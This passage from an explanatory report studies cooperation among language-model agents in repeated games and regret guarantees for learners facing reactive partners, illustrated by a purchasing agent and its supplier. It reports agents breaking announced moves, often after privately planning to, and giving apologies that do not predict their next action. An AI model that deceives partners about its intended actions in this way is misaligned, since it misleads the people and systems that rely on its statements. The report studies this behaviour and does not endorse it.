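| Public goods | Llama-4-Scout-17B | 82.6% | 63.1% | 45.8% |
| Traveler's dilemma | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 88.9% | 34.7% | 8.0% |
| Trust game | Gemma-3-12B | 51.2% | 31.8% | 9.5% |

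The problem appears least in the prisoner's dilemma, the game closest to the purchasing example. GPT-OSS-20B collapsed and Mistral-7B declined, but the other five models cooperated in almost every round once they could see any history. Because these five almost never defected, they had almost nothing to retaliate for, however much history they could see, so their results don't show how they would respond if a partner ran a probe.

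Removing memory altogether doesn't solve the problem, because a player that can't see earlier rounds can't reward cooperation. With no history visible, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated only 47% of the time in the prisoner's dilemma, and Gemma-3-12B only 3%.

Liu and colleagues think that a stray defection provokes retaliation, and that both moves then stay in the prompt and make later defections more likely. A single late payment to a supplier could have the same effect. It would stay in the prompt of the supplier's agent for two months if the prompt included the last two monthly invoices, and for nearly seven years if it included the last 80.

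The researchers tested whether the prompt's length or its content caused the decline by keeping 80 rounds of the trust game visible but replacing most of them with invented rounds of mutual cooperation. Cooperation rose substantially in all five models tested when only the latest two rounds were real, and the agents cooperated less as more real rounds were left in. A long prompt therefore doesn't destroy cooperation by itself, and the content of the record strongly affects how much the agents cooperate.

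Any sensible player would trust a partner more if it appeared to have cooperated 78 times, so this test doesn't show that the agents were misjudging their partners. The test also doesn't offer a practical remedy, because a supplier's agent that accepted invented payment records would be easy to defraud.

Games that paired an agent shown two rounds of history with one shown 80 give better evidence that long memory itself can make an agent less cooperative. Both agents went through the same events, but the one with the longer memory cooperated less. The gap was 28 percentage points for Llama-4-Scout in the trust game.

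The decline also depended on how the agents reasoned. As the visible history grew, their written reasoning contained fewer words about trust and future cooperation, while words such as "betray" and "risk" stayed about as common. The researchers then fine-tuned Mistral-7B on examples of reasoning from the public goods game, selected for attention to the long term. With 80 rounds visible, cooperation in that game rose from 50% to almost 100%. It also rose in the three games absent from the training data: from 85% to 100% in the prisoner's dilemma, from 35% to 100% in the trust game and from 17% to 96% in the traveler's dilemma.

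Liu and colleagues take this as evidence that forward-looking reasoning protects cooperation. The model is unlikely to have just memorised the name of an action, because the training transferred to new games. But 98% of the selected examples ended in cooperation, so the training may have taught Mistral to cooperate in general. A model that always cooperated would also score close to 100% against copies of itself, but a less friendly partner could exploit it.

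Explicit reasoning often reduced cooperation. In the game where the difference was largest, Llama-3.3-70B with 80 rounds visible cooperated in every round when it gave only its decision, but in just 6.9% of rounds when it had to reason first. The written reasoning often listed past defections, which may have made another defection easier to justify. A supplier that asks its agent to review the whole account before each shipment might also make the agent less cooperative.

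### Apologies between agents

The purchasing agent could apologise, and the supplier's agent would have to guess whether the apology meant anything. *From Apology to Action* (Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues, 2026) tested four commercial models between August and October 2026. The researchers told two copies of a model how the last round of a prisoner's dilemma had supposedly gone. Each copy decided whether to apologise and gave a reason, saw what the other had written, and then chose whether to cooperate. In a second experiment, an agent that apologised could also compensate its partner by taking on some of the partner's penalty points.

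The table covers cases where the apologising agent had supposedly defected while its partner cooperated. The two middle columns come from the first experiment and the last two from the second.

| Model | Agent cooperates after apologising | Partner cooperates | Agent offers compensation | Both cooperate after compensation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 96% | 66% | 29 of 30 | 29 of 29 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 46% | 8 of 30 | 8 of 8 |
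| Claude Opus 4.8 | 73% | 76% | 14 of 30 | 3 of 14 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 48% | 21% | 30 of 30 | 1 of 30 |

An apology from GPT-5.5 or Gemini was a good sign that the agent would cooperate next, but their partners often defected anyway. Claude's apologies were less reliable but still informative, because Claude cooperated only 41% of the time when it did not apologise. Mistral's apologies were a poor guide to its next move. It even apologised after rounds when it had cooperated and its partner had defected, and then it usually defected.

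Gemini's 46% is much higher than its 0.4% after a partner's defection in the earlier table. The apology may explain some of the difference, but the penalties also differed, the partner here was always a copy of Gemini, and the earlier figure includes partners that never stopped defecting.

Nagy and colleagues found that compensation was the most effective repair between people and a robot. Between agents, mutual cooperation followed compensation every time with GPT-5.5 and Gemini, but almost never with Mistral. Claude and its partner both cooperated in 9 of the 16 cases where Claude apologised without paying, and in only 3 of the 14 where it paid. The agents chose when to compensate, so these comparisons can't show that payment caused or prevented mutual cooperation.

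Some broken promises may have been mistakes. In one exchange, Claude proposed that both agents "cooperate" by choosing Option A, which was the option for defecting, and both chose it. A partner that sees only the defection would have trouble telling such a mistake from a lie.

The study also differs from a real probe because the agents apologised for defections they had not made. The researchers provided the past round, and each test ended after one more choice. The study measures whether an agent's next move matches its apology, but a supplier would also want to know whether the agent pays on time for the rest of the year.

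### Learning without training

Most of the evidence on how cooperation breaks down over a long game comes from small open models. In all of these experiments, the models' weights stayed fixed during play and the agents adapted only to what appeared in their prompts, so the experiments can't show what happens when a company also trains its agent on the results.

An agent's behaviour can change a good deal during a game even when its weights are fixed. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, placed five agents in ten-round games. Each agent wrote a private plan, announced its move and then acted. In the diner's dilemma, five diners split a bill equally, so each is tempted to order the expensive meal. Claude Opus 4.6 broke its announcement every time in the first round, before it had seen any results. It did so 6% of the time in the second round and between 12% and 28% of the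 time after that. GPT-5.2 changed in the opposite direction in a game where one player must volunteer to make a sacrifice or everyone loses. It broke 10% of its announcements in the first round and between 33% and 38% by the fifth.

The private plans also help show whether a deviation was deliberate. Where agents broke their announcements most often, they had already written the deviation into their private plans in more than 90% of cases. But GPT-5.2 had planned only 4.5% of its broken announcements in the volunteering game. A purchasing agent's planning notes could help its developer distinguish a planned late payment from a last-minute change, though the notes may not reflect what produced the decision.

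An agent can break its announcement without defecting. Llama-4-Maverick regularly announced the expensive meal and then ordered the cheap one, which left everyone better off. Shi and colleagues also found that some models treated announcements as binding while others gave them little weight. In mixed groups, this difference produced payoff gaps that appeared in the first round and lasted through all ten. A purchasing agent that announces its limit on late payments can't assume that the supplier's agent will see the announcement as a commitment.

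Jung and colleagues came closer to studying learning across games. Every pair in a group of five agents played ten rounds per episode. In later episodes, the agents saw how often the whole group had cooperated before, but not which agents had cooperated. When two of the five were told to remain cooperative, the other three cooperated more if they were reasoning models but less if they were instruction-tuned. An agent could use these group totals to estimate how forgiving partners are in general, but not to recognise a partner that had once punished it.

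Replacing the model behind an agent does change the weights, and the partner may notice a sudden difference. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, cooperation fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 6.3% for GPT-5 Mini, while in Google's Flash models it rose from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 to 56.8% for Gemini 3. If a supplier upgrades its agent, the purchasing agent's record of how the supplier's agent responded to last year's late payment may no longer predict how it will respond to the next one.

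## What a learner can guarantee when its partner reacts

A company that can't predict its supplier's strategy might want a learning method that does well with any partner. Researchers in online learning prove roughly this kind of guarantee in terms of regret, the gap between what a learner earned and what it could have earned by acting differently. The most common definition assumes that the partner would have made the same moves whatever the learner did, and a purchasing agent that minimises this kind of regret learns to pay late. Other definitions account for the partner's reaction, but no method can keep regret low under those definitions with every possible partner.

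### Regret with the partner's moves held fixed

External regret compares the learner's payoff with what the best fixed action would have earned against the moves the partner actually made. If aₜ and bₜ are the learner's and the partner's moves in round t, and r is the learner's payoff, then over n rounds

external regret = maxₐ Σ r(a, bₜ) − Σ r(aₜ, bₜ).

In the field's jargon, a learner has "no regret" if its regret per round shrinks towards zero as the game goes on.

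In the late-payment game, paying late would have earned the agent 2 more points in each month when both sides cooperated and 1 more in each month when only the agent did. External regret is the sum of these missed points, so the agent can keep it low only if it stops cooperating.

An agent that pays a tit-for-tat supplier on time for twelve months earns 36 points. If it had paid late every month and still received the same twelve prompt shipments, it would have earned 60, so its external regret is 24. An agent that pays late all year earns only 16 points, but its external regret is zero.

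Multiplicative weights, a standard method, shows how a program arrives at this result. After each round, the program credits every action with what that action would have earned against the partner's move. It chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(η × total credit), where η sets the speed of learning. Suppose the company gives such a program the record of the first twelve months and sets η to 0.1. The credits are 60 for paying late and 36 for paying on time, so the program pays late with a probability of about 92%. When the supplier retaliates, paying late earns a credit of 1 a month and paying on time earns 0, so late payment's lead keeps growing. *How to Combine Expert (or Novice) Advice when Actions Impact the Environment* (de Farias and Megiddo, 2003) points out that such a method can't connect a tit-for-tat partner's cooperation with its own cooperation.

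According to *On the impossibility of achieving no regrets in repeated games* (Schlag and Zapechelnyuk, 2012), average play converges to a correlated equilibrium, a standard solution in game theory, when every player uses one of these methods. This result is part of why the methods are popular, but it relies on each player ignoring how the others might react.

### Counting the partner's reaction

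Policy regret includes the partner's response. Arora, Dinitz and colleagues (2018), in *Policy Regret in Repeated Games*, write uₜ(a₁, …, aₜ) for the learner's payoff in round t after the whole sequence of its moves, and define

policy regret = maxₐ Σ uₜ(a, …, a) − Σ uₜ(a₁, …, aₜ).

The first sum is the total the agent would have earned by repeating a single action from the start, with the partner responding to it. Against tit-for-tat, the agent that paid on time all year has no policy regret. The agent that paid late has a policy regret of 20, because it earned 16 points and could have earned 36 by paying on time.

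Arora and colleagues prove that low policy regret and low external regret can be incompatible. With some partners, including tit-for-tat, every sequence of moves that keeps one kind of regret low makes the other grow in proportion to the length of the game. To keep external regret low against tit-for-tat, the agent has to give up cooperation, and its policy regret then grows by almost 2 points a month. Keeping policy regret low requires almost unbroken cooperation, which adds about 2 points a month to external regret.

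The paper's example is more abstract. A player earns 0.5 for repeating the same move a third time, 1 for changing after two identical moves, and 0 whenever the previous two moves differed. A player who never changes has no policy regret but a large external regret, because changing would have earned 1 in any given round. As sketched, the example seems to let a player avoid both kinds of regret, since a player who changes every second round also averages 0.5 and has no external regret. Against tit-for-tat, a player cannot avoid both.

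The conflict disappears if both players use methods that have no external regret and are "stable", meaning that the other side's last few moves barely affect what a player does next. This result is of limited use, because a stable supplier hardly reacts to a late payment anyway. In the prisoner's dilemma, two such learners end up defecting. Neither has any policy regret as Arora and colleagues define it for this result, where only a player's last few moves are replaced, because a few months of cooperation would not have changed the other's behaviour.

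A fixed action is also a weak standard of comparison for a repeated game, since it can't respond to anything. Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games*, therefore compare the learner with whole strategies, which may respond to the history of play and change over time. If J(π, φ) is the learner's total expected loss when it plays π and its partner plays φ, then

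repeated policy regret = J(π, φ) − min J(π̂, φ),

where the minimum runs over the alternative strategies π̂ that the definition allows. In their version of the prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 0.2 a round for mutual defection and 0.6 for mutual cooperation. Two learners that minimise external regret end up defecting and earn 20 points each in 100 rounds. Two tit-for-tat players earn 60. Their external regret grows in every round, but their repeated policy regret stays small, because the best anyone can do against tit-for-tat is to keep cooperating and defect in the last round.

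### Trying one strategy at a time

To measure a partner's reaction, the learner has to keep doing the same thing long enough to see it. De Farias and Megiddo turned this idea into a method. It starts with a list of strategies, called experts, and divides time into phases.

1. In phase i, the learner explores with probability 1/i by picking a strategy at random from the list. Otherwise it picks the strategy with the highest average payoff so far.
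2. The learner follows that strategy for the whole phase. The strategy's first phase lasts one round, its second lasts two rounds, and so on.
3. At the end of the phase, the learner updates the strategy's average payoff over all the rounds in which it has followed it.

This method credits a strategy only with payoffs it actually earned, unlike multiplicative weights. The table shows a possible run for a purchasing agent that has two strategies and deals with a tit-for-tat supplier.

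| Phase | Strategy | Payoffs by month | Strategy's average so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pay late | 5 | 5.0 |
| 2 | Pay on time | 0 | 0.0 |
| 3 | Pay late | 5, 1 | 3.7 |
| 4 | Pay late | 1, 1, 1 | 2.3 |
| 5 | Pay late | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.8 |
| 6 | Pay on time | 0, 3 | 1.0 |
| 7 | Pay on time | 3, 3, 3 | 2.0 |

Paying on time looks very bad in phase 2 because the supplier is still retaliating for phase 1. A learner that always tested strategies for one month at a time could keep misjudging it in this way. As the phases get longer, the first month matters less, and after phase 7 paying on time has the better record. From then on the agent mostly pays on time, and its average rises towards 3.

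This agent was lucky to explore punctual payment in phases 6 and 7, since the chance was only 1 in 12 and then 1 in 14. Counting from phase 3, the expected number of further trials of punctual payment doesn't reach two until about phase 137. By then each phase of late payment would last over ten years, and about 9,000 months would have passed. The method guarantees only the average payoff over an infinitely long partnership.

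### How often to explore

De Farias and Megiddo (2004), in *Exploration-Exploitation Tradeoffs for Experts Algorithms in Reactive Environments*, kept the phases but compared different schedules for exploring.

| Schedule | Chance of exploring in phase j | Long-run average payoff | If the partner changes later |
|---|---|---|---|
| All exploration first | 1 up to a chosen phase, then 0 | Within a margin set in advance | The agent no longer tests alternatives |
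| Fast decay | 1/j | Reaches the best available | The agent tests alternatives ever more rarely |
| Slower decay | 1/j^α, with α between 0 and 1 | Reaches the best available | The same, but less severely |
| Constant | η | Falls short by a margin that depends on η | The agent keeps testing at the same rate |

Doing all the exploration first gives the best bound for a partner that never changes. If the purchasing agent strictly alternates its two strategies, after 14 phases, or 56 months, punctual payment averages 2.25 and late payment averages 2.0, and the agent can stop exploring. But it has to decide in advance when to stop, and the right time depends on facts about the partner that it may not be able to observe.

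With fast decay, the number of phases needed grows exponentially as the allowed margin of error shrinks, compared with only polynomially under the other schedules. In the example above, exploring with probability 1/√j brings the expected number of further trials to two by about phase 13, after roughly 60 months instead of 9,000.

Constant exploration keeps up with a changing partner but never quite reaches the best payoff. Suppose every phase lasts six months and the agent explores in one phase out of ten. It picks late payment in half of those phases, so it tries late payment about once every ten years. Each trial earns 5 in the first month, 1 in each of the next five months, and 0 in the seventh, when the supplier is still retaliating. That is 11 points less than seven months of cooperation, and it lowers the agent's long-run average from 3 a month to about 2.91. If the agent explores in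 only one phase out of fifty, its average rises to 2.98, but it then tries late payment only about once every 50 years, so it could take that long to find out whether new owners would accept it.

The supplier also loses 11 points in each of these trials, and none of the guarantees include that loss. A trial under this method is much harsher than a single late payment because the agent keeps paying late for months after the supplier objects. These long phases make the measurement accurate, but they also increase both sides' losses.

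Even an agent that keeps exploring may respond slowly to what it finds, because the method averages a strategy's results over the whole partnership. For example, twenty years of bad results from paying late would outweigh the first good phase under new owners.

Shorter phases speed up learning. In the simulations in *Universal Learning of Repeated Matrix Games*, phase lengths grew so slowly that the 10,000th phase would last only about nine rounds. But if phases have a fixed length, the guarantee weakens, because the partner's reaction to the previous phase keeps distorting the results. The delays also matter less for software that deals with its partner many times a day, as long as the partner reacts just as quickly.

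### What the partner has to be like

The method can find the best strategy on its list only if each strategy has a definite long-run value. De Farias and Megiddo call a partner flexible if, for each strategy e on the list, there is a value μₑ such that

E |average payoff over the next s rounds − μₑ| ≤ c/s^τ

for some constants c and τ, with τ above 1/4, whatever happened before. However badly the learner has behaved, it can follow e for long enough and see roughly what e is worth.

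A tit-for-tat supplier is flexible towards an agent that either always pays on time or always pays late. Only the first month of a phase depends on earlier behaviour, and it changes the total by at most 4 points, so after twelve months the measured average is within a third of a point of the true value. A grim-trigger supplier is not flexible, because paying on time is worth 3 points a month before the first late payment and 0 after it.

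Whether a partner is flexible depends partly on the learner's list of strategies. If the purchasing agent adds tit-for-tat to its list, the tit-for-tat supplier is no longer flexible, because the new strategy averages 3, 2.5 or 1 a month depending on how both sides behaved just before the phase began. A win-stay lose-shift supplier is inflexible towards an agent that always pays on time, because once the supplier has turned slow it stays slow. If the agent also plays win-stay lose-shift, the two return to cooperation within two months, so the same supplier is flexible. A badly chosen list can therefore make a partner seem unforgiving when it isn't.

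Without flexibility, the method still does at least as well in the long run as each strategy did in the phases when the learner followed it. This guarantee is very weak. After one late payment to a grim-trigger supplier, paying late earns 1 a month and paying on time earns nothing, so an agent that earns 1 a month forever satisfies the guarantee.

De Farias and Megiddo later replaced μₑ with the highest long-run average that a strategy can secure from any starting point. This lets them drop the flexibility condition, but the same agent would still meet the standard. They argue that any genuine learner must make fatal mistakes in some environments, so such mistakes are not necessarily a weakness of the algorithm. That is a reasonable defense of the algorithm, but a standard that excuses fatal mistakes is a poor measure of relationship cost.

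Other guarantees require the partner to have a limited memory. In *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026), a partner has memory m if its behaviour depends only on the learner's last m policies. Once the learner has followed one policy for m episodes, the partner responds as if the learner had never done anything else. A learner can then repeat each action for a block longer than m and compare the blocks, but it learns more slowly than with a partner that doesn't react. Arora and colleagues cite a proof that policy regret over n rounds can grow as n^(2/3) when the learner sees only the payoffs of the actions it takes. External regret can be kept to about √n, at least when the learner can see what every action would have earned. Ignoring constants, over a thousand rounds policy regret would be 100 and external regret about 32.

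A partner's limited memory is not always enough to guarantee low regret. Nguyen-Tang and Arora (2024), in *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries*, study games in which a policy specifies an action for each of many situations. They prove that policy regret must grow in proportion to the length of the game against some partners with unlimited memory. Even if the partner's memory is limited and its way of responding never changes, the learner may still have to try a huge number of policies. For example, an agent that decides each quarter whether to pay on time, in any of three market conditions, has 2¹² = 4,096 possible policies for the year, and the supplier might respond to each in an unrelated way. Nguyen-Tang and Arora therefore also assume that the partner responds similarly to similar policies, in which case regret grows only as √n.

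A partner can also store information in its own behaviour. Grim trigger needs to remember only both sides' moves from last month, because it ships promptly only if both cooperated then. If it shipped slowly last month, that alone is enough to continue the punishment. Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues prove that this kind of behaviour can make low repeated policy regret impossible. They therefore assume that the partner's memory fades. For some γ below 1, with the last L rounds fixed, earlier rounds may change the probability of an action only by a factor between 1 − γ^(L+1) and 1/(1 − γ^(L+1)).

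This condition excludes even exact tit-for-tat, because a single move by the other player can change its probability of cooperating from 0 to 1. For one of their algorithms, which minimises a simplified form of the regret, γ can be at most 1/8 with two players. A supplier that meets this limit can vary its chance of shipping promptly by at most 7 percentage points between a customer who always paid on time and one who never did. Another of their algorithms allows stronger reactions, including a noisy form of tit-for-tat, but requires the partner to change its strategy slowly. The number of rounds this second algorithm needs grows at least as fast as 1/ε⁴, so halving the tolerated regret ε takes at least 16 times as many rounds.

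### Two partners and no safe first move

In the late-payment game, paying on time is a safe default for the agent because no supplier punishes it. *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies in Repeated Games* (Loftin and Oliehoek, 2022) gives an example with no safe default. The learner has two actions, its partner has three, and the cells show the learner's payoff.

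| | Partner plays 1 | Partner plays 2 | Partner plays 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learner plays 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Learner plays 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

One possible partner plays 1 for as long as the learner does, but switches permanently to 3 if the learner ever plays 2. The other does the same with 1 and 2 swapped. For example, suppose two suppliers each want orders in a different format, and each permanently moves a customer who uses the wrong one to a basic service. A new customer that doesn't know which supplier it has can't find out safely. Whichever format it tries first is wrong for one of the suppliers, and with that supplier it will earn 1 a round permanently instead of 2. The best it can do is choose the format by tossing a coin, which gives it an expected 1.5 a round with either supplier.

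Loftin and Oliehoek measure this loss by adaptive regret, which is the long-run average payoff of the best strategy on the learner's list minus the learner's own. Both payoffs include the effect of the partner's responses. Here the regret is 0.5. A longer game or a better algorithm can't reduce it, because the first move decides the outcome.

### Partners that always forgive in the end

Permanent punishment could explain this failure, so Loftin and Oliehoek consider partners that they call open-ended. The long-run value of each strategy on the learner's list does not depend on what happened before, so the learner can undo any mistake. Unlike a flexible partner, an open-ended one may take any length of time to adjust.

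Fictitious play, a simple learning rule, is open-ended in this sense when both players want the same thing. A player that uses it chooses the best reply to its partner's average behaviour so far. If a customer uses the wrong format for twelve months, a supplier that uses this rule needs more than twelve months of the right format before it adapts, and after ten years of the wrong format it needs more than ten years. The supplier always adapts eventually, but no fixed testing period is long enough for every history.

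The theorem uses a game with N actions in which the learner gets 1 if it and its partner choose the same action and 0 otherwise. The learner knows these payoffs. For any learning method, Loftin and Oliehoek construct an open-ended partner that defeats it.

If the learner always stops exploring eventually, the partner first plays at random for long enough that the learner has almost certainly settled on one of the N actions. The partner's favourite action is the one this learner is least likely to settle on, so the chance that the learner settles on it is at most 1/N. After the random period, the partner matches the learner whenever the learner's last move was the favourite, and otherwise plays at random. If the learner settles on any other action, it therefore matches the partner only 1/N of the time. Its average payoff is at most about 2/N, but choosing the favourite for ever would have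 earned 1, so its regret is nearly (N − 2)/N.

If the learner never stops exploring, the partner works out how long the learner is likely to stay with its current action. The partner plays at random until the learner has almost certainly switched, and would start matching the learner's action only after that. Any action would earn 1 per round in the long run if the learner stuck to it, but the learner keeps switching too early. It earns about 1/N per round, so its regret is nearly (N − 1)/N. Longer trials don't help, because the partner plays at random for longer too.

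For learners that may either settle or explore forever, depending on chance, Loftin and Oliehoek combine the two constructions and get a weaker bound of ½((N − 2)/N)². The table gives the values that regret can approach or exceed in a game where the highest possible payoff is 1.

| Actions | Learner that settles | Learner that never settles | Any learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | No result | 0.50 | No result |
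| 3 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.32 |
| 100 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.48 |

The phase-based method of de Farias and Megiddo never stops exploring, so it can fail in this way. This doesn't contradict their guarantee, because the partner that defeats the method is not flexible.

### How much the impossibility results prove

The theorem shows that every learner has some partner that defeats it, but not that any single partner defeats every learner. The partners in the proof are easy for other learners to handle. A learner that picked any action and stuck to it would earn 1 a round from the partner that defeats constant explorers. A learner that explored a little longer could find the favourite action of the partner that defeats those who settle.

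Designing these partners requires detailed knowledge of the learner's algorithm. An ordinary supplier doesn't know when a customer's software will next change its behaviour, and has no reason to plan around that date. The assumption that a partner has this knowledge is more plausible if thousands of companies use the same purchasing agent, since a supplier could then study how the agent behaves on other accounts. Even so, that supplier would probably use the knowledge to get better terms, whereas the partner in the proof gains nothing.

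The partner loses by behaving this way. Loftin and Oliehoek leave the partner's payoffs out of the analysis, but they present the game as two agents working towards a common goal. If the partner shares the learner's payoff in a game with ten actions, it earns about 0.1 a round forever when it could have earned 1, so no sensible partner would do this.

The results also have little bearing on a choice between paying on time and paying late, because with only two actions the proof gives no bound, either for learners that settle or for learners in general. Like the positive guarantees, the proof concerns averages over an infinite future, so even a century of losses would not change those averages.

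The theorem shows that a promise of low regret requires an assumption about the partner, even if every mistake can be forgiven. A vendor therefore cannot truthfully promise an agent that learns to cooperate with every partner. For the lookahead learners described earlier, the assumption is explicit in the list of partner types they start with.

Loftin and Oliehoek also tried a measure of regret that ignores permanent damage from early mistakes. This "open-ended regret" compares the learner's earnings with what each strategy could still earn after the worst possible history. The impossibility result still holds under this measure. For a relationship that can be damaged, the measure also has the same defect as the revised value in the phase-based method. For example, a purchasing agent that provokes a grim-trigger supplier and then earns 1 a month instead of 3 has an open-ended regret of zero.

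### Assuming a rational partner

Loftin and Oliehoek propose to assume that the partner adapts only when it has a reason to, and they sketch two ways of making this precise. The first assumes that the partner plays the best reply to its beliefs about the learner, and chooses the simplest such strategy if there are several. A partner that is certain the learner will always play 1 would play 1 as well. It would not add a permanent punishment, which would complicate its strategy and earn it nothing. The second limits how many levels of "I think that you think" the partner can reason through. They leave designing learning methods with guarantees under either assumption to future work.

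The assumption works better for coordination than for late payments. Suppose a supplier believes that 90% of customers play tit-for-tat and 10% always pay late. If it cares only about the long run, grim trigger earns it 3 a month from a tit-for-tat customer and 1 from a late payer, and no strategy does better. Always shipping promptly is simpler, but earns nothing from late payers. Grim trigger is therefore one of the simplest best replies, and a rational supplier could well choose it, because rationality rules out pointless punishment but not threats that keep customers honest.

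In a first follow-up, *Towards a Unifying Model of Rationality in Multiagent Systems*, Loftin, Çelikok and Oliehoek (2023) call agents socially intelligent if they have low external regret against every possible partner and also do well with each other, earning about as much as they would in one of the best equilibria of a single round of the game. The agents they construct share a convention, which each agent follows until its own regret passes a threshold. It then switches permanently to a method that minimises external regret.

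A probe could push such a partner into its fallback, and the partner would never return to the convention. In a coordination game, the learner can repair the damage, because a partner that minimises external regret will come to match any action the learner sticks to. The learner cannot repair it in the prisoner's dilemma, where low external regret means giving up cooperation and the only equilibrium of a single round is mutual defection. This definition counts a supplier and a customer who defect against each other as socially intelligent, but not a pair who have cooperated for years.

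Loftin, Çelikok and Oliehoek asked whether a single agent could learn to cooperate with every socially intelligent partner. *On the Complexity of Learning to Cooperate with Populations of Socially Rational Agents* (Loftin, Bandyopadhyay and Çelikok, 2024) answered that it can't without prior information, because groups may rely on arbitrary conventions. For example, members of a group might use an opening sequence of moves, like a secret handshake, to recognise each other and signal what kind of partner they are. If each side has two actions and the handshake lasts five rounds, there are 1,024 possible openings. A newcomer that has seen half of them and guesses the rest fails about 48% of the time.

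In their solution, the newcomer first studies records of group members dealing with each other, then imitates them at the start of its own partnership. Once it has learned what its partner wants, it commits to a fixed policy that gives the partner a good outcome if the partner plays its best reply. This works because a partner with low external regret will adapt to a fixed policy. The number of records needed grows exponentially with the length of the imitation, but the newcomer has to imitate for only part of the partnership. If members may instead punish a mistake forever, the newcomer has to imitate them perfectly.

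The 2024 paper also measures success by the partner's payoff. Its "altruistic regret" is how far the partner's payoff falls below what it would get in the least favourable of the game's best equilibria. None of the other measures count the partner's losses. But in the prisoner's dilemma, the comparison is again with mutual defection, so an agent whose probe lowers its supplier's payoff from 3 points a month to 1 would have an altruistic regret of zero.

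### Partners that a computer could run

The impossibility theorem might also fail if partners are limited to strategies that a computer could carry out. To defeat a learner that may either settle or go on exploring, the partner has to predict how long the learner will stay with its current action. It does this by simulating the learner, and the simulation might never finish if the learner has settled for good. Some of the partners in the proof may therefore be uncomputable. Loftin and Oliehoek left open whether a computable learner could guarantee no adaptive regret against all computable, open-ended partners. Learners that always explore can't benefit from this restriction, because a computer could run the partners that defeat them.

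In *Defensive Universal Learning with Experts*, Poland and Hutter (2005) combined an experts algorithm for reactive environments with an infinite list of strategies. They proved that their learner does "in a certain sense" almost as well as any computable strategy, although it converges very slowly. It also never stops exploring, and Loftin and Oliehoek list it among the methods that an open-ended partner can defeat.

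The closest later result is in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025), which addresses an old problem for players who reason about each other. A player should consider possible partners as sophisticated as itself, but doing so tends to require a player more sophisticated than any it considers. The paper's class of strategies contains every computable strategy and the best replies to reasonable beliefs about the class. When all players draw on this class, suitable learners come close to a Nash equilibrium, even if they don't know the game at first.

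This doesn't settle the question about computable partners, which appears to be still open. The strategies are only limit-computable, which means that a program can produce better and better approximations to them, but there may be no way to tell how close any approximation is. Also, permanent mutual defection can be a Nash equilibrium of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, even though a tit-for-tat supplier and its customer might have earned three times as much by cooperating.

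## Partners who can leave for good

A grim-trigger supplier punishes the purchasing agent permanently but keeps trading with it, which left the agent with 24 points instead of 60. If the supplier closes the account, the agent gets 5 points in the month of the late payment and nothing afterwards, so it loses 55. Suppose a supplier will either overlook the delay, which gains the agent 2 points, or close the account. Paying late then loses points on average if the chance of closure is above 2/57, or about 3.5%. The loss from closure would be smaller if the company could find a replacement supplier.

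When a supplier leaves for good, the agent also loses the chance to find out which terms the supplier would have accepted, and it has no further use for what it already knows about that supplier. An agent that has provoked a grim-trigger supplier, by contrast, can at least keep checking whether the supplier relents.

Most research on this problem concerns recommender systems, whose users can stop coming back. It builds on the multi-armed bandit, in which a learner repeatedly chooses one of several options (the "arms" of a slot machine) and sees only the reward from the option it chose. In the standard version, the learner's choices don't affect how many rounds it gets.

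### Users who leave after a bad recommendation

*Modeling Attrition in Recommender Systems with Departing Bandits* (Ben-Porat, Cohen et al., 2022) drops that assumption. Users arrive one after another, and each belongs to a type that the system doesn't know. The system recommends articles one at a time. The user clicks with a probability that depends on their type and the article's category, and each click earns the system a point. A user who doesn't click may leave and never return. Users leave with fixed probabilities, not strategically to punish the system.

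If all users are of one type, the system should always recommend the same category, though not necessarily the one with the highest click rate. If users click on a recommended item with probability P and leave after skipping one with probability Λ, the category gets P/(Λ(1 − P)) clicks per user. Suppose users click on 60% of news articles but leave after 80% of those they skip, while they click on 50% of recipes and leave after only 20% of those they skip. News then gets 1.9 clicks per user, and recipes get 5.

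When a site has several types of users, always recommending the same category of article can be a mistake. Suppose 10% of a site's users are specialists and 90% are newcomers, and everyone leaves after the first article they skip. The table shows how likely each group is to click.

| | Specialists | Newcomers |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced article | 95% | 10% |
| Introductory article | 90% | 50% |

By the paper's formula, a site that recommends only advanced articles gets 2.0 clicks per user, and one that recommends only introductory articles gets 1.8. The best policy recommends three introductory articles and then switches to advanced ones, which gets 2.43. Most newcomers have left by the fourth article, so a user who remains has a 39% chance of being a specialist. The site learns this from articles that both groups find reasonably acceptable. In the paper's own example, the best policy beats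 the better fixed category by only about 0.00001 clicks per user, so the benefit of switching depends heavily on the numbers used.

The site also has to learn the click probabilities, which it does by trying whole policies on successive users. Ben-Porat and colleagues prove that their algorithm's regret over T users grows roughly as √T, so the average loss per user falls to about a tenth as the number of users rises from 100 to 10,000. The proof covers a single user type, and also two types and two categories when users leave after the first skipped article.

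*Churn-Aware Recommendation Planning under Aggregated Preference Feedback* (2025) assumes that the system already knows what each type of user likes and only has to work out which type it is serving. For a broad class of such problems, the best policy stops exploring after a finite number of recommendations. This result depends on each user's type staying the same, but a long-term partner's type may change, for example when a supplier changes owners.

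### Early users pay for later ones

A regret bound limits the total loss over all users, regardless of how that loss is distributed. Total regret is 500 clicks whether a system loses five clicks on each of its first 100 users and none on the next 9,900, or 0.05 clicks on each of the 10,000. Learning algorithms tend to follow the first pattern because they have the least data at the start. Early users who leave for good never see the better recommendations that their departures helped produce, while later users benefit without bearing those losses. This may not matter much for articles, but it would for tutoring or debt advice. Low total regret does not mean that the losses are fairly distributed or that the early users agreed to take part.

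The bound is also of little use to a company with one supplier, because that supplier is the first user and no others follow. A vendor that runs the same purchasing agent for thousands of companies has a stream of partners to learn from, but the suppliers of its first customers would bear most of the burden of exploration.

### Exploring while the partner is satisfied

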